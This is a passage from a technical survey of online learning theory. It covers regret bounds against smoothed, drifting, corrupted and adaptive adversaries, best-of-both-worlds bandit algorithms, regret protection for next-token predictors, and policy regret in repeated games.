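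The adversary then spends ten rounds on each mark in turn. In each round, the mark appears with probability 0.05, the most that $\sigma$ allows, and otherwise the blank script appears. The first time a mark appears, the predictor can do no better than guess its result at random. About 400 of the marks appear at least once, so the predictor makes about 200 mistakes. A predictor that knew the base distribution would know all 1,000 marks beforehand, so it could use the halving algorithm and make at most nine mistakes.

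When the base distribution is unknown, $1/\sigma$ generally moves out of the logarithm, and regret becomes of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this bound ten times as large, but it raises Blanchard and Kpotufe's bound for a known base distribution by less than a fifth.

Chen and Yu prove this rate for predicting numbers under squared error, with arbitrary answers, and show that no method can do substantially better even when the rules are linear functions of two or more inputs. Blanchard had reached the same rate in 2025, but only for regret against the best rule on average, and left open whether regret against the best rule in hindsight could also be sublinear. Chen and Yu's method shows that it can, but the method is impossible to run in practice because it applies Hedge to $(2T+1)^T$ experts, a number with about 43,000 digits for 10,000 rounds. They also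 report a concurrent method for yes-or-no answers that finds the best rule for a set of data only once per round, but its regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

The difference between a known and an unknown base distribution is larger for probability forecasts under logarithmic loss. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, assume that the answers are random and that one forecaster in the comparison class always gives the true probabilities. In their main example, regret is of order $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, when the base distribution is known, but must grow at least like $\sqrt{dT(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$ when it is unknown, even against an oblivious adversary. At $\sigma=0.5$, where the adversary can at most double the probability of any input, this lower bound is already of order $\sqrt{dT}$. To rule out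 infinite losses, their methods mix a little of the uniform distribution into every forecast, so that a 0% chance becomes, say, 0.5%.

An unknown base distribution also makes the assumption harder to refute. If half the marks fall in a tiny interval, the base distribution may favour that interval.

For some classes, the predictor does not need to know the restriction. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that for pass marks and an honest examiner, the cautious rule that did well on i.i.d. marks has sublinear regret whenever any method does. They find similar methods for all classes with VC dimension 1 and for linear rules, including cases where no rule fits perfectly. It is an open question whether such methods exist for every class.

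### When it helps the adversary to see the draws

In the games that Rakhlin and colleagues study, an adversary gains nothing from seeing the predictor's forecasts, although it may still respond to the items drawn at random. Blanchard and Kpotufe study two versions of a more restricted adversary. The oblivious version must fix all 10,000 distributions before the first draw, while the adaptive version can choose each one after seeing the earlier inputs and predictions. For some classes, the predictor can learn against the oblivious adversary but not against the adaptive one.

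The difference shows in a maze where every fork leads to a million corridors, each corridor leads to another fork, and no two routes ever rejoin. A rule is a route through the maze, and the answer for a corridor is "yes" if it is on the route. In each round the adversary chooses a fork, and one of that fork's corridors is picked at random.

If the adversary has to list the forks beforehand, the predictor can say "no" every time. The randomly chosen corridor lies on any given route with a probability of at most one in a million, so over 10,000 rounds no fixed route is expected to make more than 0.01 fewer mistakes than the predictor. An adaptive adversary tosses a coin for each answer. After a "yes" it moves to the fork at the end of that round's corridor, and after a "no" it stays where it is. The predictor is wrong half the time, while one route almost certainly fits every answer, so the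 regret is about 5,000.

A predictor that can learn pass marks or linear rules against Blanchard and Kpotufe's oblivious adversary can also learn them against the adaptive one, though perhaps more slowly. This includes linear rules that adjust only the last layer of a neural network. Liu and Roy's bounds for the two kinds of adversary depend on different measures of complexity, and they leave open whether the gap between the bounds is real.

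Past data are weak evidence that restrictions this general hold, because an opponent who was free to choose other distributions may not have used them yet.

### Losses that drift

Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, rule out no distributions. Their "stochastically extended adversary" may choose any distribution in each round, and the regret bound depends on how much noise and how much change there turns out to be. The predictor chooses one or more numbers, and the loss is a convex function of them. Let $\bar v$ be the typical size of the noise in the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the predictor's choice. Let $\bar w$ be the typical change in the expected gradient from one round to the next, and let $D$ be the width of the range the predictor can choose from. The regret is then of order

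$$D(\bar v+\bar w)\sqrt T,$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$. On i.i.d. data $\bar w$ is zero, and on a fixed sequence $\bar v$ is zero. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Take daily forecasts of a town's electricity demand, on a scale from 0 to 1, with squared error as the loss. The gradient is twice the forecast error. If demand varies randomly by about 0.05 and its expected value moves by 0.01 a day, $\bar v$ is 0.1 and $\bar w$ is 0.02. Over 10,000 days the expression comes to 12, while the corresponding worst-case figure is 200. If a new factory suddenly raises demand by 0.3, that adds at most 0.6. But if demand swings between 0 and 1 every day, $\bar w$ is 2 and we are back at 200. (For squared error in particular, Sachs and colleagues have a better bound, which grows only like $\log T$.)

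Their method predicts that each gradient will equal the previous one and makes smaller adjustments when these predictions have been poor. It does not need to separate noise from change. With one observation per distribution, nobody could tell whether a rise of 0.1 was noise or a real shift. The original method does need to know $D$, and its best settings also depend on how steep the losses can get. *Parameter-free Algorithms for the Stochastically Extended Adversarial Model* (Wang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements, though the regret of its algorithms can grow faster with the size of the best choice.

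So there is little to check in advance apart from the shape of the loss. If the data are worse than expected, the bound rises towards the worst case but remains true. The bound's weakness is that regret still compares the predictor with the best single number for all 10,000 days, which is a poor forecast when demand drifts a long way.

In one special case, an adversary chooses the data, but they arrive in random order. The user can sometimes make this assumption true by shuffling the data, instead of checking it. For example, an examiner with a full stack of exam scripts can shuffle them before marking, but a weather forecaster cannot change the order of the days.

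### Streams that a simulator can imitate

Scientists often have a working model of a process that is far from i.i.d., such as the weather or the spread of a disease. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that independence is "often hard to verify, or even justify, in practice" and assume access to a simulator instead. The inputs may come from any random process, with any dependence between rounds. The rule that gives each input its answer must be fixed before the inputs are drawn, so the answers cannot change in response to the predictions.

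What the predictor can achieve depends on what the simulator can do:

- If it can only generate whole streams from scratch, and a rule in the class is always right, regret can be of order $d\log T$. If no rule in the class is always right, regret may have to grow in proportion to $T$, even for some classes with VC dimension 1 and a perfect simulator.
- If it can also continue the actual stream from any point, regret is of order $\sqrt{dT(1+K)}$, whether or not any rule fits.

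Here $K$ is the simulator's error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of bits by which the simulator underestimates the stream's log-probability, so if $K=3$, it typically gives the stream one eighth of its true probability. Errors add up over rounds. With $d=1$ and constants ignored, a perfect simulator gives a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds. An error of a hundredth of a bit per round raises this to about 1,000, and an error of one bit per round leaves no guarantee.

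Voitovych and colleagues construct a universal simulator, which need not be specific to the stream because it imitates every process that a reasonably fast computer program could generate. With this simulator, a single method can learn any class of finite VC dimension on all such streams, as long as some rule in the class is always right. The regret depends on the length of the shortest fast program that generates the inputs, and the running time grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

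The coin-tossing adversary in the exam example does not contradict this, even though a short program can run it. If the coin tosses happen during the stream, no pass mark was fixed beforehand. If they happen first, any program that generates the right midpoints must contain the results of all 10,000 tosses, and a program that long gives no useful bound.

If a simulator outputs probabilities and another model gives the actual stream $2^{100}$ times as much probability, the simulator's error is very probably not small. A simulator that wins such comparisons may still have a large error, because there may be a better model that nobody has thought of. Whether the answers are fixed beforehand is a separate question, which has to be judged from how they arise.

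### Sets of probabilities

Every assumption so far describes the whole stream, but a modeller may know something about only one part of it. Infra-Bayesian models allow for this by using a set of probability distributions instead of the single one in an ordinary Bayesian model. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, each model assigns such a set to every decision the learner could make. The sets are convex, meaning they include every mixture of their members. In each round, nature may use its full knowledge of the past to pick any distribution from the set, and the learner plans for the worst one.

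For example, a farmer can harvest today, with a guaranteed loss of 0.4, or wait, with a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Under an ordinary model with a 35% chance of rain, waiting is better because its expected loss is 0.35. An infra-Bayesian model might specify only that the chance is between 20% and 50%. The worst-case expected loss from waiting is then 0.5, so the farmer harvests.

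The learner starts with several models and does not know which is right. The paper's algorithm runs an imaginary betting market in which each model has a bettor, and sets forecasts so that no bettor can win without limit. If one of the models is true, the forecasts must eventually settle inside that model's set, since its bettor would otherwise keep winning. Defensive forecasting works similarly. The algorithm's bounds are not tight, but they are good enough to determine when regret can grow more slowly than $T^a$ for some $a < 1$. The paper does not consider the algorithm's running time.

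A true infra-Bayesian model is easier to find than a true Bayesian one, because it only has to contain the right distribution. But data can still refute an infra-Bayesian model. If it rains on 600 of the next 1,000 days, the farmer's range of 20% to 50% is almost certainly wrong. A range of 10% to 70% would be consistent with that record, but it would raise the worst-case expected loss from waiting to 0.7. A range of 0% to 100% could never be refuted, and it would allow an unrestricted adversary again.

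## Can one predictor do well on both random and adversarial streams?

A single predictor, called a best-of-both-worlds predictor, can come close to the best possible regret on both random and adversarial data without being told which it will receive. Handling both adds little regret if the predictor receives the losses of all the experts, but if it receives only the loss of the one it chose, the added regret depends on how far the adversary can react to its choices.

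### Random data as a special case

Any low-regret algorithm can already learn from i.i.d. data, by an argument called online-to-batch conversion. Suppose Hedge has run through 10,000 i.i.d. rounds, and we want a single fixed rule for new data from the same source:

1. Before each round, Hedge has a set of probabilities for following the 16 experts. These depend only on earlier rounds, so their expected loss in that round equals their expected loss on a fresh item.
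2. We save all 10,000 sets of probabilities and pick one at random. Its expected loss on a fresh item is Hedge's expected total loss divided by 10,000.
3. Hedge loses at most 118 more than the best expert in hindsight, who on average loses no more than any expert named in advance. The rule we picked is therefore wrong at most 118/10,000, or 1.2 percentage points, more often than the best expert.

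If the best expert is wrong 40% of the time, the rule is wrong at most 41.2% of the time.

Results about past rounds apply to fresh items only because of the i.i.d. assumption. Perdomo and Recht stress that a regret bound describes only the outcomes that have occurred. That later outcomes will resemble them is a separate assumption, and no statistic of the past outcomes can show whether it holds.

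An error much smaller than 1.2 points is often achievable. If the other 15 experts are wrong 50% of the time, the leader after 10,000 rounds is the best expert, except with probability below $10^{-20}$. The conversion gives a weaker guarantee partly because it applies a worst-case regret bound to a stream that is far from the worst case, and partly because it picks from all the saved rules, including early ones based on very little data. Even for an algorithm whose regret stops growing at 85, the conversion gives a bound of 0.85 points. This bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/T$, while the probability that the leader is the wrong expert shrinks exponentially.

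### Tuning the learning rate to the losses

To gain more from easy data, a predictor has to adapt during the stream. It can adjust its learning rate to the observed losses, or test whether the data look random and switch algorithms if they do not.

When all losses are visible, Hedge with a falling learning rate already does well on both kinds of stream, but it lowers the rate on a fixed schedule even when the data are easy. AdaHedge, by de Rooij and colleagues, lowers the rate only in response to the losses.

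The proof of Hedge's bound allows for an error of up to $\eta/8$ in each round. The actual error is

$$\delta_t=h_t+\frac{1}{\eta_t}\ln\sum_i p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta_t\ell_{i,t}},$$

which is close to zero if the experts all have the same loss or if one expert has nearly all the weight. The predictor can calculate $\delta_t$ after each round, and AdaHedge sets its next learning rate to

$$\eta_t=\frac{\ln N}{\delta_1+\dots+\delta_{t-1}}.$$

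AdaHedge therefore begins as follow the leader and becomes more cautious as the errors add up. Its regret is at most twice the total error, which leads to the bound

$$\text{Regret}_T\le 2\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T}\ln N}+\frac{16}{3}\ln N+2.$$

In the running example, this bound is about 32 if the best expert makes 20 mistakes and 183 if the best expert makes 4,900. AdaHedge does not require $T$ or $L^*$ in advance.

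AdaHedge can still lower its learning rate too much. Suppose the first of two experts is wrong in rounds 1 and 2, and then the two alternate being wrong, starting with the second. Follow the leader has a regret of only one half, because the second expert never loses the lead. AdaHedge makes some early errors and lowers its learning rate, which spreads its weight more evenly between the experts and causes more errors. When de Rooij and colleagues ran it on this stream for 1,000 rounds, its regret came close to the worst-case bound.

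Running Hedge with follow the leader and AdaHedge as its two experts could add a regret of 59 over 10,000 rounds, far more than the better of the two may have on its own. De Rooij and colleagues' FlipFlop algorithm instead alternates between them. It adds up the errors $\delta_t$ separately for each mode and switches when the current mode's total exceeds a fixed multiple of the other's. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow the leader, plus 4.64. If follow the leader has a regret of 1, FlipFlop's is at most about 10, and on any stream in the running example it is at most about 590. Some of the factor of 5.64 also appears in simulations, so it is not due only to a loose proof.

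*Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) shows that some worst-case bounds imply low regret on random data automatically. These bounds depend on $V$, the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between the loss of the expert followed and that of the best expert. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a regret $R$ of at most $\sqrt{V\ln N}$ on every stream, ignoring constants, and that the data are random with a gap of $\Delta$. Each round in which the predictor follows a worse expert adds at most 1 to $V$ but at least $\Delta$ to the expected regret. On average, then, $V\le R/\Delta$, and

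$$R\le\sqrt{\frac{R\ln N}{\Delta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\le\frac{\ln N}{\Delta}.$$

The algorithm does not have to detect that the data are random. The paper applies this idea to Squint, an algorithm for experts, and MetaGrad, an algorithm for convex losses. It also replaces the gap with a weaker requirement, the Bernstein condition, under which $V$ may shrink more slowly than $R$. A number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 describes how closely $V$ follows $R$, and regret is of order $T^{(1-\kappa)/(2-\kappa)}$. This is constant for $\kappa=1$, which includes streams with a gap, and $\sqrt T$ for $\kappa=0$. For $\kappa=1/2$ it is $T^{1/3}$, which over 10,000 rounds is about 22, compared with 100 for $\kappa=0$.

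### Random streams with some corruption

A stream may be mostly random but contain some false data. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that recommends adverts and receives misleading feedback from malicious users. In the paper's model, the experts' losses are drawn from a fixed distribution. An adversary sees these losses and may alter them before they are shown to the predictor, which still incurs the true losses. The amount of corruption, $C$, is the largest change to any expert's loss in each round, summed over all rounds. For example, if every loss is 0 or 1 and the adversary flips an expert's loss in 100 rounds, $C$ is 100.

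A few false reports might seem able to do lasting damage by turning the predictor away from the best expert early on. Amir and colleagues prove that the damage is limited:

1. Regret on the true losses is at most $2C$ more than regret on the altered ones.
2. On the altered losses, Hedge with a fixed learning rate has a regret of at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta V$.
3. The inequality $V\le R/\Delta$ still holds, where $R$ is the expected regret on the true losses, because the altered losses also lie between 0 and 1.
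4. Together, $R\le \ln N/\eta+2C+\eta R/\Delta$. Setting $\eta=\Delta/2$ gives

$$R\le\frac{4\ln N}{\Delta}+4C.$$

With 16 experts, a gap of 0.1 and $C=100$, the bound is 511 for a stream of any length. Hedge's worst-case bound plus $2C$ is smaller over 10,000 rounds, at 318, but rises to about 1,380 over a million rounds.

Hedge with a falling learning rate achieves the same order, $(\ln N)/\Delta+C$, without knowing the gap $\Delta$ or the amount of corruption $C$. No algorithm can avoid regret proportional to $C$. If one expert is always right and another always wrong, but the adversary makes them look equally good for the first $C$ rounds, the predictor can only guess between them during those rounds and loses $C/2$ on average.

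When the algorithm lowers its rate, it should also recalculate every weight from the total losses at the current rate. If it only multiplies the old weights by a new penalty, early losses keep the high rate that applied when they occurred. Amir and colleagues show that the regret can then be of order $C/\Delta$, so with a gap of 0.1, the same corruption does about ten times as much harm.

### Seeing only the chosen option's loss

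A website that shows a visitor one of 16 adverts can record whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the other 15. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play. The predictor must keep trying options that look poor, because their past results may have been due to chance or they may have since improved.

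Before 2012, the usual methods suited only one kind of data. On random data, an algorithm called UCB1 has regret that grows like $\log T$, but an adversary can make its regret proportional to $T$. Exp3, a version of Hedge for bandits, keeps its regret to about $\sqrt T$ against an adversary, but in its original form does no better on random data. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, combined the two kinds of guarantee by testing for randomness. With two options, their algorithm has three phases:

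1. It chooses between the options with equal probability until one is clearly better.
2. It mostly chooses the better option but keeps trying the other. If the first phase lasted 1,000 rounds, it tries the worse option with probability 10% in round 5,000 and 5% in round 10,000.
3. If the data stop looking random, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

During the second phase, the predictor checks that the better option's lead stays between one third and five thirds of its lead at the end of the first phase. It also compares two estimates of each option's average, which should agree on random data. The first is the plain average over the rounds in which it chose that option. The second covers all rounds and weights each observed result by the inverse of the probability of choosing that option, so a result from a 10% choice counts ten times. The checks must be strict enough to limit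 what an adversary can do without failing them, but random data must still pass even though the predictor rarely tries the worse option.

Bubeck and Slivkins call their algorithm a proof of concept. With $K$ options, its regret is of order $(K/\Delta)\log^2 T\log K$ on random data and $\sqrt{KT}\,(\log T)^{3/2}\log K$ on adversarial data. For 16 options and 10,000 rounds, the second expression is about 31,000, more than the number of rounds. The permanent switch is also a drawback on a corrupted stream, because after a short disturbance the algorithm can lose the lower regret of random data for all remaining rounds.

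Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use one algorithm with no tests. It estimates each option's total loss by the same inverse weighting, and in round $t$ it chooses option $i$ with probability

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2(\hat L_{i,t-1}-x_t)^2},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

Here $\hat L_{i,t-1}$ is option $i$'s estimated total loss, and $x_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. As an option's estimated loss falls further behind, its probability shrinks with the inverse square of the gap, much more slowly than under Hedge.

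This also happens to suit random data. After $t$ rounds, an option with a gap of $\Delta$ is about $\Delta t$ behind, so the algorithm tries it with a probability of roughly $1/(\Delta^2t)$. Over $T$ rounds, this adds up to about $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ tries. Each adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is of order $(\log T)/\Delta$. More tries would add unnecessary regret, and far fewer would make the algorithm too likely to settle on the wrong option.

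Zimmert and Seldin's worst-case regret bound for Tsallis-INF is $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ for $K$ options and $T$ rounds, or 1,601 for 16 options and 10,000 rounds. If 15 of the options have a gap of 0.1, their bound for random data is lower than the worst-case bound only after about 360,000 rounds. In simulations on random data, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. They also built a stream in which the options' average losses changed over time while the gaps between them stayed fixed. On that stream, the regret of Thompson sampling and UCB1 grew almost in proportion to $T$, while the regret of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically.

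Tsallis-INF also tolerates corruption, but Zimmert and Seldin count the altered losses as the ones the predictor suffers. By this measure, the effect of heavy corruption grows only like $\sqrt C$, so four times as much corruption adds twice as much regret. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) studies problems in which each option's loss is a linear function of its known features, so trying one option also reveals something about others. For a finite set of options, Zhao and Tan's method has a corruption term that grows like $\sqrt C$ and depends on the gap as $\Delta^{-129/256}$. They prove that no method can in general do better than $\Delta^{-128/256}$. They also construct a case with infinitely many options where no method can keep the effect of corruption to order $\sqrt C$.

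### Why an adaptive adversary makes bandits harder

The guarantee for Tsallis-INF compares the predictor with the option that is best on average over all the ways the game could go. Against an oblivious adversary, this gives the usual expected regret. An adaptive adversary can produce a different stream each time, and a different option may be best on each, so expected regret, which uses the best option for each stream, can be larger than the regret the guarantee bounds. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, prove that this difference can be very large.

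Suppose option A always has a loss of 1/2, and option B has a loss of 1 with probability 5/8 and otherwise 0. A predictor that does very well on random data will rarely try B. The adversary exploits this as follows:

1. It divides the stream into phases, each three times as long as the one before. The number of phases grows like $\log T$.
2. If the predictor tries B fewer than about $\log^2T$ times in all, there must be a phase in which it tries B fewer than about $\log T$ times.
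3. From the start of that phase, the adversary makes B the better option, with a loss of 1 only 3/8 of the time. With so few tries, B may by chance continue to look bad, and the predictor then loses an average of 1/8 per round in a phase longer than all earlier ones together.

If the predictor notices the change, it may do better than either option alone, because it used A while A was better and B afterwards. Its regret is then negative. Against an oblivious adversary, these gains can offset the rare large losses, as they do in an algorithm by Auer and Chiang. An adaptive adversary prevents the gains by making B bad again as soon as the predictor starts trying B more often.

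Consequently, if an algorithm's regret on random data grows more slowly than $\log^2T$, an adaptive adversary can make its expected regret grow almost in proportion to $T$. The algorithm of Bubeck and Slivkins avoids this, but its regret on random data is of order $\log^2T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the additional factor of $\log T$ is about 9. Auer and Chiang's result matters mainly for long streams, because with their constants its lower bound on regret is trivial for fewer than about two million rounds.

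### Protecting a trusted baseline

A hospital that tries out new treatment rules may care more about not doing worse than its standard treatment than about matching the best rule in hindsight. Hedge guarantees both only to within order $\sqrt T$. In March 2026, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis introduced COMPASS-Hedge in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*. When all losses are visible, it gives a stronger guarantee against doing worse than a chosen baseline. It mixes the baseline's choices with Hedge's, staying close to the baseline at first and giving Hedge more weight as evidence against the baseline builds up. It also estimates how much regret to allow for and doubles that estimate whenever the losses exceed it.

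| Guarantee | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| Against the baseline, on any permitted stream | $\log^2T$ |
| Against the best expert, on adversarial data | $\sqrt{T\ln N}\,\log^2T$ |
| Against the best expert, on random data with a gap | $(\ln N)(\log^2T)/\Delta$ |

These guarantees matter mainly for long streams. Ignoring constants, $\log^2T$ is 85 over 10,000 rounds, not much below Hedge's 118, but over a million rounds it is 191, compared with 1,180 for Hedge. The adversarial expression is about 14,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. Some additional regret is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues proved in 2008 that an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the best expert must sometimes also have regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the average of the experts.

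COMPASS-Hedge also restricts adaptive adversaries. The expected losses in a round may depend on earlier play, but the total size of these reactions over any $n$ rounds must be at most of order $\sqrt n$. A spammer who responds to every decision of a filter breaks this condition. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) removes the condition for problems such as choosing a route, where the predictor sees the delay only on the roads it uses. Its method requires the baseline to use every road with positive probability, because protecting the baseline may otherwise leave a better road unexplored.

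### Next-token predictors

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The same kind of model can predict the next price or the next day's demand, and people may base decisions on its forecasts. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) asked whether decisions based on such forecasts can have low regret even if an adversary picks the sequence. In their main example, the decision is a guess at the next token. The comparison class is the set of constant guesses, which for yes-or-no outcomes are "always yes" and "always no".

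If a model has learned the true distribution perfectly, choosing the best action for each of its forecasts gives an expected regret of zero or less. But an adversary need not follow that distribution, and Cover's argument applies to any model used this way because the choice of action is never randomised.

Mohri and colleagues therefore choose actions at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with how good each action looks. When the action is a guess at the next outcome, they guess "yes" with probability proportional to $e^{\sqrt T q}$ and "no" with probability proportional to $e^{\sqrt T (1-q)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $q$ is the model's probability of "yes". With 10,000 rounds, they guess "yes" 88% of the time when the model's probability is 51%, and 55% of the time when it is 50.1%.

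Randomised guesses can still do badly if the model's forecasts never change. A model that always gives "yes" a one-third chance leads almost always to a guess of "no", which is wrong almost every time if every outcome is "yes". The Pólya urn model does better. It starts with one ball for "yes" and one for "no", adds a ball of the matching kind after each outcome, and forecasts the share of "yes" balls. Randomised guesses based on these forecasts are the same as those of Hedge with a learning rate of $\sqrt T/(t+1)$. Their regret is at most about 180 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 59 for Hedge with the best fixed rate for two experts.

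Any model can get similar protection with a test and a switch. The modified model starts with the original forecasts and compares the regret they would have caused with the regret of the urn. If the original forecasts fall too far behind, it uses the urn from then on. Sequences that come from the original model seldom trigger the switch, because the model's forecasts are right for them. Mohri and colleagues prove that for $k$ possible actions, the original and modified models differ by at most $kT^{-\alpha}$ in the probability they give to any set of sequences. The user chooses $\alpha$, and a larger value makes the switch rarer but allows more regret before it happens.

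For yes-or-no guesses over 10,000 rounds with $\alpha=1$, the two models differ by at most 0.0002. Although this change to the model is negligible, the regret may not be, because the test allows the original model to make about 1,280 more mistakes than the urn. Regret per round still tends to zero on longer streams. The method requires knowing what decision the forecasts are for, although Mohri and colleagues extend the regret guarantee to unknown decisions when there are only two possible outcomes.

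All this assumes that the model can use the whole past, but many models can use only a fixed number of recent tokens, called the context window. A model with such a window can still have low regret, for example by running Hedge and restarting it each time the window has passed. It is harder to protect an existing model while barely changing it. Mohri and colleagues construct a model whose window is half the length of the stream and prove that every modification with the same window either changes the probability of some set of sequences by more than 1/24, or has a regret of more than 1/24 per round on some stream, or both. That much regret amounts to over 400 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. To check an old forecast, the modified model would need the tokens that the forecast used, and some of these are no longer in the window.

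A longer window solves the problem. With $m$ additional tokens, regret per round is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, and the probabilities change by at most $m^{-\alpha}$. But the constants are large, so on a stream of a million tokens with $\alpha=1$, even 100,000 additional tokens guarantee a regret of about 0.06 per round.

Mohri and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can approximate the test and the switch with four additional layers. They then trained three small transformers with a context window of 1,024 bits. They trained the first on sequences in which each of the first 512 bits was 1 with probability 1/3 and each of the rest with probability 2/3, and the second on urn sequences. They trained the third, the protected model, on the same data as the first, plus the parts of urn sequences that came after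 the first model's regret had become high.

The urn model and the protected model both had regret per bit close to zero or below on eight random sources. Four sources had probabilities that were fixed or changed once, and four had probabilities that rose and fell periodically. On the original data, the protected model kept the first model's regret of about −0.16 per bit. This is close to the ideal, because guessing the likelier bit is right two thirds of the time and a constant guess is right half the time.

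| Compared with the first model | Average difference in next-bit probabilities | Difference over whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different random start | 0.016 | 0.42 |
| Protected model | 0.020 | 0.76 |
| Urn model | 0.153 | 1.00 |

The protected model's forecasts for single bits differed from the first model's only slightly more than a retrained copy's did. These small differences add up over whole sequences, and the difference of 0.76 is far larger than the negligible change the theorem allows. The regret tests were also easier than the theorem's setting, because all eight sources drew their bits independently and none reacted to the predictions or was built to defeat the model.

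## What if the forecasts themselves change what happens next?

When a stream responds to the predictor, a disastrous choice can still have low regret, because regret doesn't account for the outcomes a different choice would have produced.

Suppose all 16 experts give the same advice in every round, and an adaptive adversary can react to the predictor's earlier choices. If the predictor follows expert 1 in round 1, the adversary makes the shared advice wrong in all 9,999 later rounds. If the predictor starts with any other expert, the advice is always right. In both cases the predictor has the same total loss as every expert, so its regret is zero. But a predictor that starts with expert 1 makes 9,999 mistakes that it would have avoided by starting with another expert.

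### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use an example of this kind to argue for a different measure. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the choices $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be the choices the predictor actually makes. Policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

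Ordinary regret has $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the last sum. This means the predictor follows expert $y$ while the adversary still reacts to the predictor's real choices, a situation that could never arise. Against an oblivious adversary, the two measures are equal.

A predictor can even have low ordinary regret when it causes its own losses. If some choice always leads the adversary to make every option fail in the next round, a predictor that keeps repeating that choice has almost no regret.

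No predictor can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory, because the adversary can punish the choice made in round 1 and nothing the predictor learns later can undo the damage. Hedge starts by following each of the 16 experts with probability 1/16, so its expected policy regret in the example is 9,999/16, or about 625. With any other starting probabilities, the adversary can punish the most likely first choice and cause at least as much expected regret.

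Less hostile opponents can cause the same problem. Arora and colleagues describe one that copies the calculations of Exp3, the version of Hedge for bandits, and sets each option's loss equal to the probability Exp3 gives it. Exp3 ends up choosing all the options equally often, so with 16 options it loses 1/16 per round, or about 625 over 10,000 rounds. A player who stuck to one option would lose very little per round in the long run.

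A guarantee becomes possible if the adversary forgets. Suppose the loss depends only on the current choice and the last $m$ choices. A cost for switching suppliers is an example with $m=1$. Arora and colleagues take any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds, then give it the average loss of the block as if it were a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current choice and reacts as if the predictor had always made it. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

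$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer blocks waste fewer rounds on switching, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With Exp3 and the best block length, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. For two options, 10,000 rounds and a memory of one round, the best blocks are 16 rounds long and the bound is about 1,890. A memory of ten rounds raises it to about 4,100. Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a lower order than $T^{2/3}$.

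### Opponents in repeated games

Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret, and sometimes a predictor cannot have both. The following game has two options and is a slight variation on one from Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*:

| Last two choices | Current choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the same | the same again | 0.4 |
| the same | the other option | 0 |
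| different | either option | 1 |

A player who never switches loses about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is the best possible total. But the other option would have lost nothing in each of those rounds, so the ordinary regret is 4,000. A player who alternates loses about 10,000 and has almost no ordinary regret, because by then both options always fail. The policy regret is about 6,000. (In the original, repeating a choice loses 0.5, and a player who switches after every second round then does well by both measures.)

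An opponent who follows such a table is trying to make the measures conflict. The 2018 paper also considers opponents who want a high payoff for themselves. If both players use low-regret algorithms that change their probabilities slowly, as Hedge and Exp3 do, both also have low policy regret, because a change in one player's moves then has only a small effect on the other's next moves.

Two players with low regret may still both do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players with low ordinary regret end up defecting, for an average payoff of 0.2 each. If both instead play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they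 average 0.6 each. Their ordinary regret is high because defecting would have given a higher payoff against the moves the other player actually made, and ordinary regret ignores the retaliation that would have followed.

Liu and colleagues therefore define "repeated policy regret", which compares the player with a whole strategy that may react to the other players and change over time. The earlier definitions are too narrow for this. The 2012 result requires the effect of each choice to end after $m$ rounds, but a single defection between two tit-for-tat players makes them take turns defecting forever, although each remembers only one round. The 2018 definition compares the player only with fixed actions.

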